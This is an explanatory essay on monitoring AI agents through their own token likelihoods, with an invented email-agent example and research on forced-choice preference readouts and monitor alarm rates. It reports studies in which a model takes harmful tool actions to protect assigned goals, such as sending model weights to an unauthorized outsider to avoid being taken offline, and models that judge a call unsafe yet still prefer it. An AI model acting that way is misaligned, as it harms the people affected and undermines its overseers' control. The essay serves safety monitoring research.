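# Using a language model's own likelihoods to monitor its behavior

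## What a language model's likelihoods are and what a monitor needs from them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To generate text, a sampler picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. AI agents act through the same loop by writing tool calls, which are short commands such as "send this email" that other software carries out. So the model assigns a probability to every action the agent could take, including those it doesn't take.

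A likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to a given token or string in a given context. Likelihood monitoring uses these probabilities to track a model's behavior. Researchers have proposed ways to infer from them what a model prefers, how sure it is of an answer, what reward it acts as if it were pursuing, and which actions or inputs are unusual for it. These proposals differ a good deal in their assumptions, but they share the same arithmetic and all depend on who can see the likelihoods.

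Suppose an office manager has told an email agent to tidy an inbox. Message 417 is a supplier's complaint, which the company may need to keep. The agent can write `archive_message(417)`, which files the message, or `delete_message(417)`, which destroys it. All the numbers given for this agent are invented.

### From scores to the chance of an action

The last layer of a model gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A function named the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that a token v with logit z(v) gets

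p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u.

Suppose the token that opens the archive call has a logit of 6, the token that opens the delete call has a logit of 3, and all other logits are too low to matter. The softmax then gives archiving a probability of 0.9526 and deleting a probability of 0.0474. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit would not change them. The difference between two tokens' logits, called the logit margin, determines the odds between them. A margin of 3 means odds of e³, or about 20 to 1.

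A tool call spans several tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. If the call had three tokens (real models would split it into more), they could be the tool's name, the message number and the closing bracket. Suppose that after either name, the number has probability 0.80 and the bracket 0.99. The delete call then has probability 0.0474 × 0.80 × 0.99, or about 0.038, and the archive call about 0.754.

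Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so people add their logarithms instead. The log-probabilities of the three tokens in the delete call are −3.05, −0.22 and −0.01, which sum to −3.28. A string's surprisal is the negative of this sum, so it is higher when the model assigns the string a lower probability. The delete call's surprisal is 3.28 and the archive call's is 0.28. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal per token. It is about 3.0 for the delete call, as if each token had been one of three equally likely options, and about 1.1 for the archive call.

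Averaging over tokens can hide an improbable choice. If the delete call also had to include a routine form of 47 nearly certain tokens, its perplexity would drop to about 1.07, lower than that of the short archive call, even though the choice to delete would be just as improbable. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) avoids averaging by scoring each step of a model's reasoning by its least probable token, which it found to be the most informative way to combine token likelihoods.

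A token's chance of being sampled also depends on the sampling settings. The sampler usually divides every logit by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At temperature 0.5, the email agent's margin doubles to 6 and the delete token's chance falls to 0.0025; at temperature 2, the margin halves and the chance rises to 0.18. A sampler may also exclude the least likely tokens. In Google's *GenerationConfig*, the reference page for its Gemini models' settings, a "top-p" threshold of 0.9 keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. The archive token's probability is already above 0.9, so this agent would never delete anything, even though the model gives the delete token some probability. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the equivalent page for its models, describes a setting that adds a bias to any token's logit before sampling. A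 bias of 3 on the delete token would make the two tokens equally likely.

When a model samples at temperature 1 with no cut-off and no bias, its likelihoods are the chances of each output. Other evidence about a model doesn't give these chances directly. An explanation the model writes is another output and may not match its behavior. A log of past actions records only what happened. If the agent archives message 417, the log contains nothing about deletion, but the likelihoods show that in about one run in twenty the agent would have started a delete call from the same position. Repeated sampling can estimate the same number, but more slowly. A hundred reruns would produce about five such calls, give or take two. The figure holds only for that exact context. It can change if the instruction is different or the agent reads the earlier emails in a different order.

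### One action, many strings

The 0.038 above is the probability of one string, but a monitor needs the probability of an event, the destruction of message 417. The agent could also make the same call with the message number in quotation marks (0.009, say), or write `archive_message(417, folder="Trash")`, naming a folder that the mail server empties every night (0.004). The probability of the action is the sum over all the strings that bring it about, here about 0.051, and the plain call accounts for only three quarters of it. A check on the first token alone would count the last variant as harmless, because it starts with the harmless tool's name.

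*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions. "Computer" and "PC" name the same thing and split its probability, so a right answer can lose to a wrong one that has fewer synonyms. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the splitting cannot change which option wins as long as the total probability of all strings outside the list is less than the gap between the top two options. The email agent meets this condition, with 0.21 outside the two plain calls and a gap of 0.72. But someone monitoring for a rare bad action needs to know its total probability, not just which option ranks first, and each omitted string that would carry out the action lowers that estimate by the string's full probability.

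Nobody can list every string, so the usual approach is to learn a mapping from strings to meanings and add up the probabilities of strings with the same meaning. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that it is unclear which meaning a string like "probably heads" should map to. For agents, the mapping is usually another language model. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, put a model in charge of a simulated mailbox where it could protect its assigned goal only by making a harmful tool call. They sampled many runs and had a judge model label each one as harm, refusal or neither. The share of runs with a given label estimates the total probability of all the wordings that fit that label. This estimate is subject to sampling noise and the judge's mistakes. In a hand check of 30 mailbox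 runs, the human label matched the judge's on 25.

### Preference, confidence and intent

Likelihoods describe only what the model is likely to write. A readout, meaning any procedure that turns likelihoods into a claim about the model, has to add an assumption, and people often add it without noticing. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced Google's log-probability feature to developers by saying that the model's reasoning "is no longer a black box." The feature returns the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives, so drawing conclusions about the model's reasoning from them requires a further assumption.

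On the preference reading, the model wants the more probable option more. Jaipersaud and Creager use this reading when they state a conflict between a goal and a harm, offer two labeled options, and take the odds between the labels as the model's preference. They average over prompts with the options swapped because the odds must depend on the outcomes, not on the letter A or the order of the options. Even then, "wants" may be too strong. The email agent might put 0.95 on archiving merely because most tidied inboxes in its training text had been archived.

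On the confidence reading, more probable means more likely to be true. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which is about agents that call tools needlessly, defines an agent's confidence in a token as the token's log-probability. Wagner and Abend argue that this step is unsound, using the example of a coin biased toward heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text will reproduce how often people write "heads", which need not be 60%. A model trained to give the best single answer should put all its probability on heads, because that guess is right most often. Both models may be doing exactly what they were trained to do without giving heads a probability of 0.6. Wagner and Abend's is a position paper, but Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested models of the time on similar questions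 and found that the identity, order and frequency of the words all shifted the probabilities. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model write "60%" in its answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) classes such a written number as a separate source of evidence, and it may not agree with the token probabilities. For either kind of probability, one has to measure calibration, which is how well the probabilities match how often the thing turns out true.

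On the intent reading, an action that is probable now is one that the agent has planned. This seems to me the weakest of these inferences. If the email agent handles twenty messages and has a separate 0.0474 chance of choosing deletion at each, it will choose deletion at least once in 62% of runs without any plan to do so. Conversely, an agent that plans to delete message 417 after the manager has logged off would put nearly all its probability on archiving until then. A single distribution over the next action is not enough to distinguish these cases, so evidence of intent would have to come from how the likelihoods change over a run, or from changing the circumstances and seeing what happens.

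### Who can see the numbers

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide outside access into three levels. Black-box access lets outsiders send prompts and see outputs, grey-box access includes some internals, such as log-probabilities, and white-box access includes everything, with the ability to retrain the model. They say log-probabilities make estimates less noisy, but also let outsiders infer details the developer may want to protect, such as the model's size. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

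A monitor with access to the model's weights can compute the full logits and score any string in any context, whether or not the model wrote it. A monitor that sees only the top few log-probabilities has much less information. OpenAI's interface returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), which used full distributions for open models and top-20 lists for OpenAI's, had to add a bin for the probability that fell outside its answer categories. The email agent's delete token would be on the list, but a token with a chance of one in 10,000 might not be, and the list doesn't show how the delete call would have continued. OpenAI also documents the feature for tokens in a message's content, while tool calls are in a separate field, so it isn't clear that a monitor would get probabilities for the agent's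 actual command.

Outsiders can mostly only get samples from the strongest public models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to leave log-probabilities and temperature out of any request that uses reasoning, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and the tail cut-offs. It also rules out prefilling, where the user writes the opening of the model's reply, so outsiders can't insert the start of a delete call and see how the model continues. Anthropic's compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface ignores requests for log-probabilities. None of these limits apply to OpenAI and Anthropic themselves.

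The access a monitor needs depends on the readout. Confidence, taken as the log-probability of the chosen token, requires only that one number, which repeated sampling can approximate. Measuring a preference between two labeled answers requires both labels' log-probabilities. A list of the top 20 tokens is enough if it includes both labels; otherwise, the monitor can sample repeatedly and count the answers. Tracking intent means scoring, at many points in a run, actions the agent did not take, which requires either full logits or repeatedly restarting the run from each point. The implicit reward compares a trained model's likelihood for a response, π, with that of a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the trained model's starting point. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives it as β ln(π/π_ref). Computing it requires scoring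 access to both models.

### How good an alarm has to be

A monitor turns likelihoods into a score, such as surprisal, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate (or power) is the share of bad actions that set off the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly picked bad action scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

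A monitor's detection rate or false-alarm rate can mislead when reported alone. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a log-probability monitor on artificial token streams, some healthy and some stuck in a confident loop of repeated text. The monitor caught 42% of the loops but also raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams. Because the streams were built to expose one mechanism, these rates are a poor guide to typical performance. The mechanism is real, though. A monitor that looks for surprising tokens can't detect a mistake the model makes confidently, such as an email agent assigning a probability of 0.99 to deletion when it shouldn't delete.

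Log-probabilities have had middling results as monitors of real models. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tested monitors on a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, as it worked through mathematics problems. A separate model trained to grade reasoning steps detected more than 90% of the failures, while Mistral's own log-probabilities detected about half. *CURA* (2026) tested ways to detect a computer-using agent's false claims to have finished a task. The best log-probability measure scored 0.687, below several signals based only on the agent's actions. Log-probabilities still have the advantage of requiring almost no extra computation once one has access to them.

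Monitoring is harder when bad actions are rare. If an agent takes one bad action in 10,000, even a monitor far better than those above, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, will raise mostly false alarms. In a million actions, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct. Perfect detection would raise that figure only to 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 11,000. An alarm from this monitor isn't enough to justify stopping an agent, but the monitor can narrow a million actions to about ten thousand for a slower and more expensive check, while keeping 90% of the bad ones.

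## Reading a preference from the probabilities of two answers

A forced choice is a prompt that states two options, labels them A and B, and asks for a single letter. A single pass through the model gives the probabilities of both letters, so we can compare them without waiting for an agent to face the same choice on its own.

Suppose someone asks the model behind the email agent whether it would rather archive message 417 (A) or delete it (B). The numbers are again invented. At the answer position, the token A has a logit of 7 and the token B has a logit of 3, a margin of 4 in favor of archiving. Applying the softmax to these two tokens alone gives archiving a probability of 0.982. The sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), gives the same probability directly from the margin d. Both calculations leave out every other token, so the result is the same whether A and B hold nearly all of the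 model's probability or almost none of it.

Some of the margin may come from the model's preference for a letter rather than an outcome. Suppose that swapping the options, so that B now means archiving, lowers the margin for archiving from 4 to 2. The average, 3, estimates the preference for archiving itself. The remaining 1 is a bonus for the letter A, which raises the margin in the first order and lowers it in the second. Averaging cancels the bonus exactly only if it adds the same amount to the logit in both orders. The sigmoid of the average margin is 0.953, while the average of the two probabilities is 0.931, and a strong letter bias can make this difference much larger. Jaipersaud and Creager wrote five versions of each question and used both orders, so each of their margins is an average over ten prompts.

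### Where the method came from

Reading preferences from answer probabilities grew out of attempts to survey language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) used the next-token probabilities of the answer letters to calculate a model's distribution of answers to opinion-poll questions, excluding the option to refuse. It then compared this distribution with human respondents' answers.

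Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models*, gave the main argument for looking at probabilities. They found that directly measured probabilities reveal judgments that one can't reliably recover by asking the model to state them. This finding only partly supports the forced choice, which combines the two methods by asking a question in words and then measuring the probability of a label. It can therefore have the same weaknesses as prompting.

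Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, worked without token probabilities because many commercial interfaces did not expose them. They described a moral scenario with two possible actions, sampled answers repeatedly, and counted how many chose each action, averaging over wordings and option orders. They told models not to refuse, discarded refusals and invalid answers, and assigned each action a probability of one half when a question produced no valid answer. A model that always refuses therefore gets the same score as one that chooses each action equally often.

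### Many choices on one scale

A margin compares only two outcomes. To rank many of them, researchers usually fit a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each outcome i a score u(i) and predicts that

P(i over j) = σ(u(i) − u(j)),

so the margin between two outcomes is the difference between their scores. If three outcomes have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their margins must be 2, 1 and 3. A language model that preferred the top outcome to the middle one, the middle one to the bottom one, and the bottom one to the top one would not fit any set of scores. The quality of the fit is therefore a test of whether the choices are consistent. Fourteen outcomes form 91 pairs, and the scores have only 13 free values to explain them with, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

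Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known use of this approach in *Utility Engineering*. They collected 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked each prompt ten times and counted the answer letters instead of reading logits. They also fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry in which each outcome's utility is normally distributed with its own mean μ and variance s². The probability of preferring x to y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s²(x) + s²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

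A single scale predicted choices left out of the fit better in larger models than in smaller ones. Circular preferences fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. The rankings changed little when the researchers changed the language, the punctuation or the option labels. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense."

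The finding that drew the most attention was a set of exchange rates between lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives from each country, then compared the quantities that had equal utility. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. If two curves share the slope a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the gap between their intercepts, so a tenfold rate needs a gap of only 2.3a. A modest but consistent preference in the model's choices can therefore produce a very large ratio, and errors in the fitted gap are magnified in the same way.

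Letter bias can also look like indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first, but it consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues read this as a way of expressing indifference in a format that doesn't allow it, and they showed that averaging over both orders improves the fit. But a fixed bias toward the letter A would produce the same answers whenever it outweighed a small, real preference. Suppose a preference for one outcome contributes 1 to the logit margin and the bias toward A contributes 4. The margin in favor of that outcome is then 5 when it is listed as A and −3 when it is listed as B. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.52, which looks like indifference, but averaging the margins gives 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Reading the logits could separate the two explanations,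 which is hard to do by counting how often the model answers A or B.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function can always be fitted to a fixed list of choices, and that the real test is a new case. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After an audit, they kept 100 ladders and compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer a better version of the outcome to that statement. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the ladders' win-rate curves rose or stayed level at every step. The score did not simply rise with model size. Without written reasoning, it was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4.

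The 59.5% is hard to interpret because a completely flat curve passes the test, since it never falls, while a single small dip fails it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, with notably flat curves. The base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no post-training, scored 10.1% even though a steadily changing curve fitted its win rates very closely. So Ajayi and colleagues have probably not shown that the preferences are mostly noise. Their better evidence is the contrast within single models. Opus 4.6 ordered the rungs of a ladder correctly 98% of the time when it compared them directly, but its choices barely responded to the same differences when it compared the rungs with outside statements.

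A stable ranking could still have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the elicitation on seven recent models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other pieces for a pretend competition, whose sponsor would fund a given outcome if the entry won. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred entries written for a highly ranked outcome to entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain.

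The tasks don't explain this finding, because the models could vary the quality of their work and the judges could detect it. Responses won 76.8% of comparisons when the models were urged to try hard, but only 40.5% when a harmful cause was attached. The finding is good evidence against treating a fitted utility as a motive behind everything a model does. It doesn't contradict the museum-fire result, where the model still had to choose between outcomes, because forced choices may predict other choices reasonably well but hardly predict effort.

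### Weighing a goal against a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager use preference scales as an intermediate step. They study conflicts in which causing harm would protect a goal, similar to those in many safety tests, such as one where a model discovers that blackmailing an executive would prevent its own replacement. All of their results come from one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

The experiment pairs each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, giving 252 conflicts. The goals range from keeping a website available for an hour to preventing a hundred deaths. The harms fall into six categories and range from a false notice about a minor service to canceling an emergency dispatch. In each conflict, the model must choose between performing the harmful action to achieve the goal and refusing, which means giving up the goal. The margin d is positive when the model favors the harmful action.

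They measured the importance of the goals and the severity of the harms separately. One set of prompts asked which of two goals would be worse to lose, and another asked which of two harmful actions would be worse to perform. A Bradley–Terry scale fitted each set almost perfectly, agreeing with the direction of 99% of the goal comparisons and 98% of the harm comparisons. None of these prompts paired a goal with a harm. That makes the next step a real prediction, because the researchers then tried to recover the conflict margins from the two scales with the formula

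d ≈ α + β(G) × importance − β(H) × severity.

On conflicts left out of the fit, the formula explained 55.8% of the variance in the margins. Importance alone explained 23.4% and severity alone 30.2%. Leaving out every conflict that involved a particular goal or harm hardly lowered the 55.8% figure, so the formula can predict margins for conflicts involving a new goal, as long as someone has measured that goal's importance.

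The formula is additive, meaning that a more important goal moves the margin toward harm by the same amount whatever the harm is. Jaipersaud and Creager tested whether some categories of harm are exceptions by letting each category shift the margin. A model might treat deception and coercion as off limits because safety training targets them, much as some people refuse to trade certain things for anything. The R² rose only to .590, which suggests that this model weighed even coercion against the importance of the goal.

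Fitting a separate effect for each goal and each harm, with no interactions between them, raised the R² to .810. Most of the variation the two scales don't explain is therefore specific to individual goals and harms. Asking a model how bad a harm is doesn't fully reveal how much weight the model will give that harm when a goal is at stake.

### From a chosen letter to an action

A model may not act on the answer it picks, so the researchers ran a test in two stages. The model first answers the forced choice with A or B. A second message then tells it to act and offers two tools, one to carry out the harm and one to decline. The message also says that both actions are still permitted and that the model may reconsider.

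The chance of a harmful act follows from the two ways of arriving at one. Let w be the probability that the model picks the harmful letter. At sampling temperature τ this is σ(d/τ), since the temperature divides the margin. Let q₁ be the probability of a harmful act after the harmful letter, and q₀ the probability of a harmful act after the refusal letter. The model can pick harm and then act on it, with probability w × q₁, or pick refusal and act harmfully anyway, with probability (1 − w) × q₀. Nothing else leads to a harmful act, so

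P(harm) = (1 − w) q₀ + w q₁ = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) σ(d/τ).

The logits give w, but q₀ and q₁ have to be estimated from experiments. Sampling alone would be inefficient, because a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 gives almost no examples of what it does after choosing harm. Jaipersaud and Creager inserted each letter into the transcript as if the model had chosen it, then sampled the action that followed. The model acted harmfully after 2,483 of 2,520 inserted harmful letters and 71 of 2,520 inserted refusals. After adjusting for wording and order, they estimated q₁ at .981 and q₀ at .034. Letting the two values differ between conflicts barely improved the predictions.

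In one of the conflicts, the goal is to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes and the harm is sending proprietary model weights to an unauthorized outsider. Averaged over ten prompts, the harmful letter had a probability of 0.84. The route through the harmful letter contributes 0.84 × 0.981, or 0.824, and the route through refusal contributes 0.16 × 0.034, or 0.005, for a predicted harmful rate of about 0.83. When the model chose its own letter in 30 runs, it picked the harmful one 24 times and acted accordingly every time, a rate of 0.80. (The prediction is approximate, because the 0.84 is for temperature 1 and the runs used 0.7.)

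The formula also implies that the margin would do little to help rank the conflicts that a model almost always refuses by risk, and those conflicts matter most to someone looking for rare harm. If a model picks the harmful letter once in 1,000 tries, the predicted rate of harm is about 3.5%, nearly all of it from q₀. But q₀ may not be 3% in those conflicts, because the 71 harmful acts may have clustered in conflicts where the model would have picked harm if left alone.

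The 98% figure measures follow-through on a choice already in the transcript, which is much easier than predicting an act nobody asked about. The prompt had named the harm, reduced the decision to two options and recorded an answer, and the tools then offered the same two options. A model would pass just by keeping its actions consistent with its earlier text. The model was also told that it was in a fictional sandbox, and models may behave differently when they know they are in a test. Most of the 252 conflicts were also easy to predict, because the harmful rate was near 1 in 135 of them and near 0 in another 62.

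### The same conflicts inside a mailbox

Jaipersaud and Creager then moved 94 of the conflicts into more realistic settings, and the forced choice became a much poorer guide. They first kept the two letters but placed the question in a fictional scenario. The new margins roughly followed the line −7.53 + 1.10d, where d is the margin from the bare question. On that line, the model reaches even odds in the scenario only if it favors harm by about 940 to 1 on the bare question. The scenario preserved the order of the conflicts better than the margins themselves, with a rank correlation of .69 (1 would mean an identical order). The bare forced choice can therefore suggest which conflicts to examine first, but its probabilities can't serve as estimates of how often the model would do harm. It's also unclear how much of the shift came from the fiction, since the question changed from which outcome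 the model would prefer to what it would do next.

Replacing the two letters with a free response had the opposite effect, raising the average probability of harm from .375 to .478 when the model described its next step in a sentence and to .738 when it had to issue a tool call. The researchers split the harmful rate into two factors: how often a response settles the conflict, either by doing the harm or by refusing it and accepting the loss, and how often a settled response is harmful. The product is .917 × .521 for sentences and .869 × .849 for tool calls. Asking for a tool call instead of a sentence hardly changed how often the model settled the conflict, but it made the settled responses harmful much more often.

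The last three settings used the simulated mailbox, with tools for reading messages and acting on them. In the most explicit setting, the messages were already open and a note described the harmful action as the only way to protect the goal. Another setting removed the note, so the model had to infer the action from the messages. The most realistic setting had no note and left the messages unopened. The table shows the average harmful rate in each setting beside the results for the conflict about model weights.

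| Setting | Harmful rate, 94 conflicts | Harmful outcomes, model-weights conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, two letters | .375 | probability below .001 |
| Scenario, one sentence | .478 | 10 of 10 |
| Scenario, one tool call | .738 | 10 of 10 |
| Mailbox, harmful action named | .453 | 10 of 20 |
| Mailbox, messages open | .254 | 7 of 20 |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | .028 | 1 of 20 |

The .028 is low largely because the model never settled the conflict in 84% of those runs. It refused in only about 13%. In one run about the model weights, the model listed its inbox, opened a single unrelated message and reported that no action was needed. A more capable agent would probably read its mail, so the rate could rise with the next model even if its preferences stayed the same. Among the runs in which the model did settle the conflict, the harmful share also fell, from .590 with the note to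 about .18 with the messages unopened. That decline is less certain, because it might not hold for a different set of goals and harms.

The conflict about model weights is the more worrying case for a monitor. In this scenario, the model gave the harmful option a probability below one in 1,000 in all ten two-letter prompts, yet it took the harmful action in all ten written answers and all ten tool calls. A likely reason is that the forced choice described the action as transferring proprietary weights to an unauthorized outside party, while the written answers described it as sending a "checkpoint bundle" to an accreditation panel. The scenario stated that no outsider was authorized to receive the bundle, but the model had to make that connection itself, and the task didn't require it to. A forced choice measures how the model responds to an action that someone else has already described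 as harmful.

### When the first token is not the answer

In the scenario about model weights, the most probable token was a letter, so the model was answering the question, but often a model isn't. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable option letter with the answer that six models from that period went on to write. On 414 opinion questions, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama model in the test, and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version. Many of the mismatches were refusals. A model about to write that it has no opinion still assigns some probability to each letter, and this method counts the most probable letter as the model's view.

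Examples in the prompt can also distort the readout. When Wang and colleagues showed the 70B model a sample question with the answer C, C was the most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction without an example. The written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers are more robust to prompt changes than first-token probabilities, and advised against relying on the probabilities alone.

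*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with reading an answer from the first token. The model may open with something other than a label, as in "I believe the answer is A." Or the first token may match a label without being an answer, as in "A possible answer could be C." The paper's remedy for both, where the developer allows it, is to prefill the response with text that ends just where the label should come. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this raised the measured accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 33.9% to 72.1%, so the ordinary readout had missed about half of the correct answers the model could give. Jaipersaud and Creager's prompts end with "Final answer:", which should help in a similar way.

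A simple check is to add up the probabilities of the permitted answers before discarding the rest. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a reading-comprehension question inside a prompt that asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with five numbers to choose from. In one case, Qwen3-4B put a probability of nearly 1 on the letter A, because it had started to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion. Rescaling those five to sum to 1 still produced a normal-looking forecast, so the error would have been easy to miss without the check.

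Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts obtained this way predicted readers' success no better than chance, with an AUROC of .493. Supplying the start of the reply raised the AUROC to .615. A low total probability for the two answers is a warning, but it doesn't make their ratio meaningless. Guo and colleagues also examined a standard measure of confidence that compares the tokens "True" and "False". On trivia questions, these two tokens together usually had a probability below one in 10 million, yet their ratio separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of .860. Anyone using such a ratio has to check it against the outcome it is supposed to predict.

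### Judging an action unsafe and preferring it anyway

A monitor could also ask the model to judge an action rather than choose between outcomes. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a judgment agrees with the model's preference among tool calls. The researchers built workplace scenarios in which a tool call would run but would violate a stated policy, such as one on consent or data retention. In one prompt, they asked the model to label the call ALLOW or BLOCK. In another, they asked for its next action and compared the log-probability of the forbidden call with those of its alternatives.

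In 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B judged the forbidden call BLOCK but still scored it higher than the alternatives 16 times. Mistral Small 3.2 did this 35 times, and Gemma 3 27B did it all 60 times. No agent carried out the calls. The scores were per-token averages, which have a drawback for long calls, so the counts may not match what the models would do when sampled.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the cause was that information about safety gets lost inside the model by the time it picks an action. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations during the judgment task and applied it unchanged to the activations during the action task. It separated permitted calls from forbidden ones with a best AUROC between .756 and .875, depending on the model, so the activations still contained much of the information.

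The judgment had little influence on the model's action. Some changes to the activations reliably pushed the judgment toward BLOCK. When the same changes were applied while the model was choosing an action, they had between 1.0% and 3.6% of the effect of equally strong changes designed to shift the action directly. When the judgment and the action were part of one continuous transcript, pushing the judgment harder toward BLOCK affected the later action no more than a random push of the same size.

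Writing the word BLOCK into the prompt, however, strongly shifted the preferred action in all three models. This fits the two-stage test, where an inserted letter almost completely determined the next action. A choice written in the context seems to work as an instruction, regardless of where it came from. If that is right, the close match between letter and action in that test depends on the letter being in the context, and an agent at work normally has no such letter there. For Gemma, a monitor that asked about each forbidden call would have received the correct answer 60 times out of 60, but the forbidden call remained the preferred action every time.

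## How written reasoning changes what the probabilities show

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and that reasoning becomes part of the context for the action. If one letter inserted into a transcript can almost determine what a model does next, a few hundred words of its own reasoning probably can too. The probability of an action just before the model takes it therefore depends heavily on which chain of thought the model happened to write.

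Suppose the email agent now reasons before it deals with message 417. In some runs it concludes that the company may need the complaint, and the probability of deletion is then 0.01. In others it concludes that the message is clutter, and the probability is 0.99. Before the agent has written anything, the probability of deletion is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

P(action) = Σ P(chain) × P(action | chain), where the sum runs over every possible chain.

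If 5% of runs reach the "clutter" conclusion, the overall probability of deletion is 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.059. A monitor that reads the likelihoods at the moment of action gets either 0.99 or 0.01, never 0.059. If 60% of runs reached that conclusion, deletion would be ten times as likely, but the monitor would still get the same two numbers. As with any confident mistake, an alarm based on surprisal would fail to go off in nearly all the runs that end in deletion.

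The sum has far too many terms to compute, but it can be estimated by sampling some chains and averaging the action's probability after each. With 100 chains, the estimate in this example would usually fall between 0.04 and 0.08. Averaging the log-probabilities instead and exponentiating the result would give 0.013, which is much too low.

### Two readings of unfinished reasoning

A monitor is more useful if it gives a warning before the reasoning is over. One method, the early forced answer, is to cut the reasoning short, add the marker that closes it and the opening of an answer, and measure the probabilities of what comes next. Another, prefix resampling, is to leave the unfinished reasoning (the prefix) open, have the model complete it many times, and count how often the monitored action follows. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) calls this kind of resampling the standard counterfactual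 tool for interpreting chains of thought. Both methods require the model to continue from supplied reasoning, so outsiders can't use them on models that don't allow prefilling.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) gives one reason the two methods can disagree. It defines the commitment as the probability that a forced answer is correct, and the verdict as the probability that the model's eventual answer will be correct. If two chains of reasoning both have a verdict of 50%, stopping early raises the chance of a correct answer in a chain with a commitment of 75% and lowers it in one with a commitment of 25%.

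The verdict already averages over everything the model might write next, so its expected value after the next step equals its value now. This makes it a martingale, as is the probability that an agent will delete a message. If the probability of deletion starts at 0.059, it can reach 0.5 in at most 12% of runs, and at least half of those runs will end in deletion. This probability already accounts for how rare deletion is, so a monitor that used its exact value would avoid the many false alarms that rare actions usually cause.

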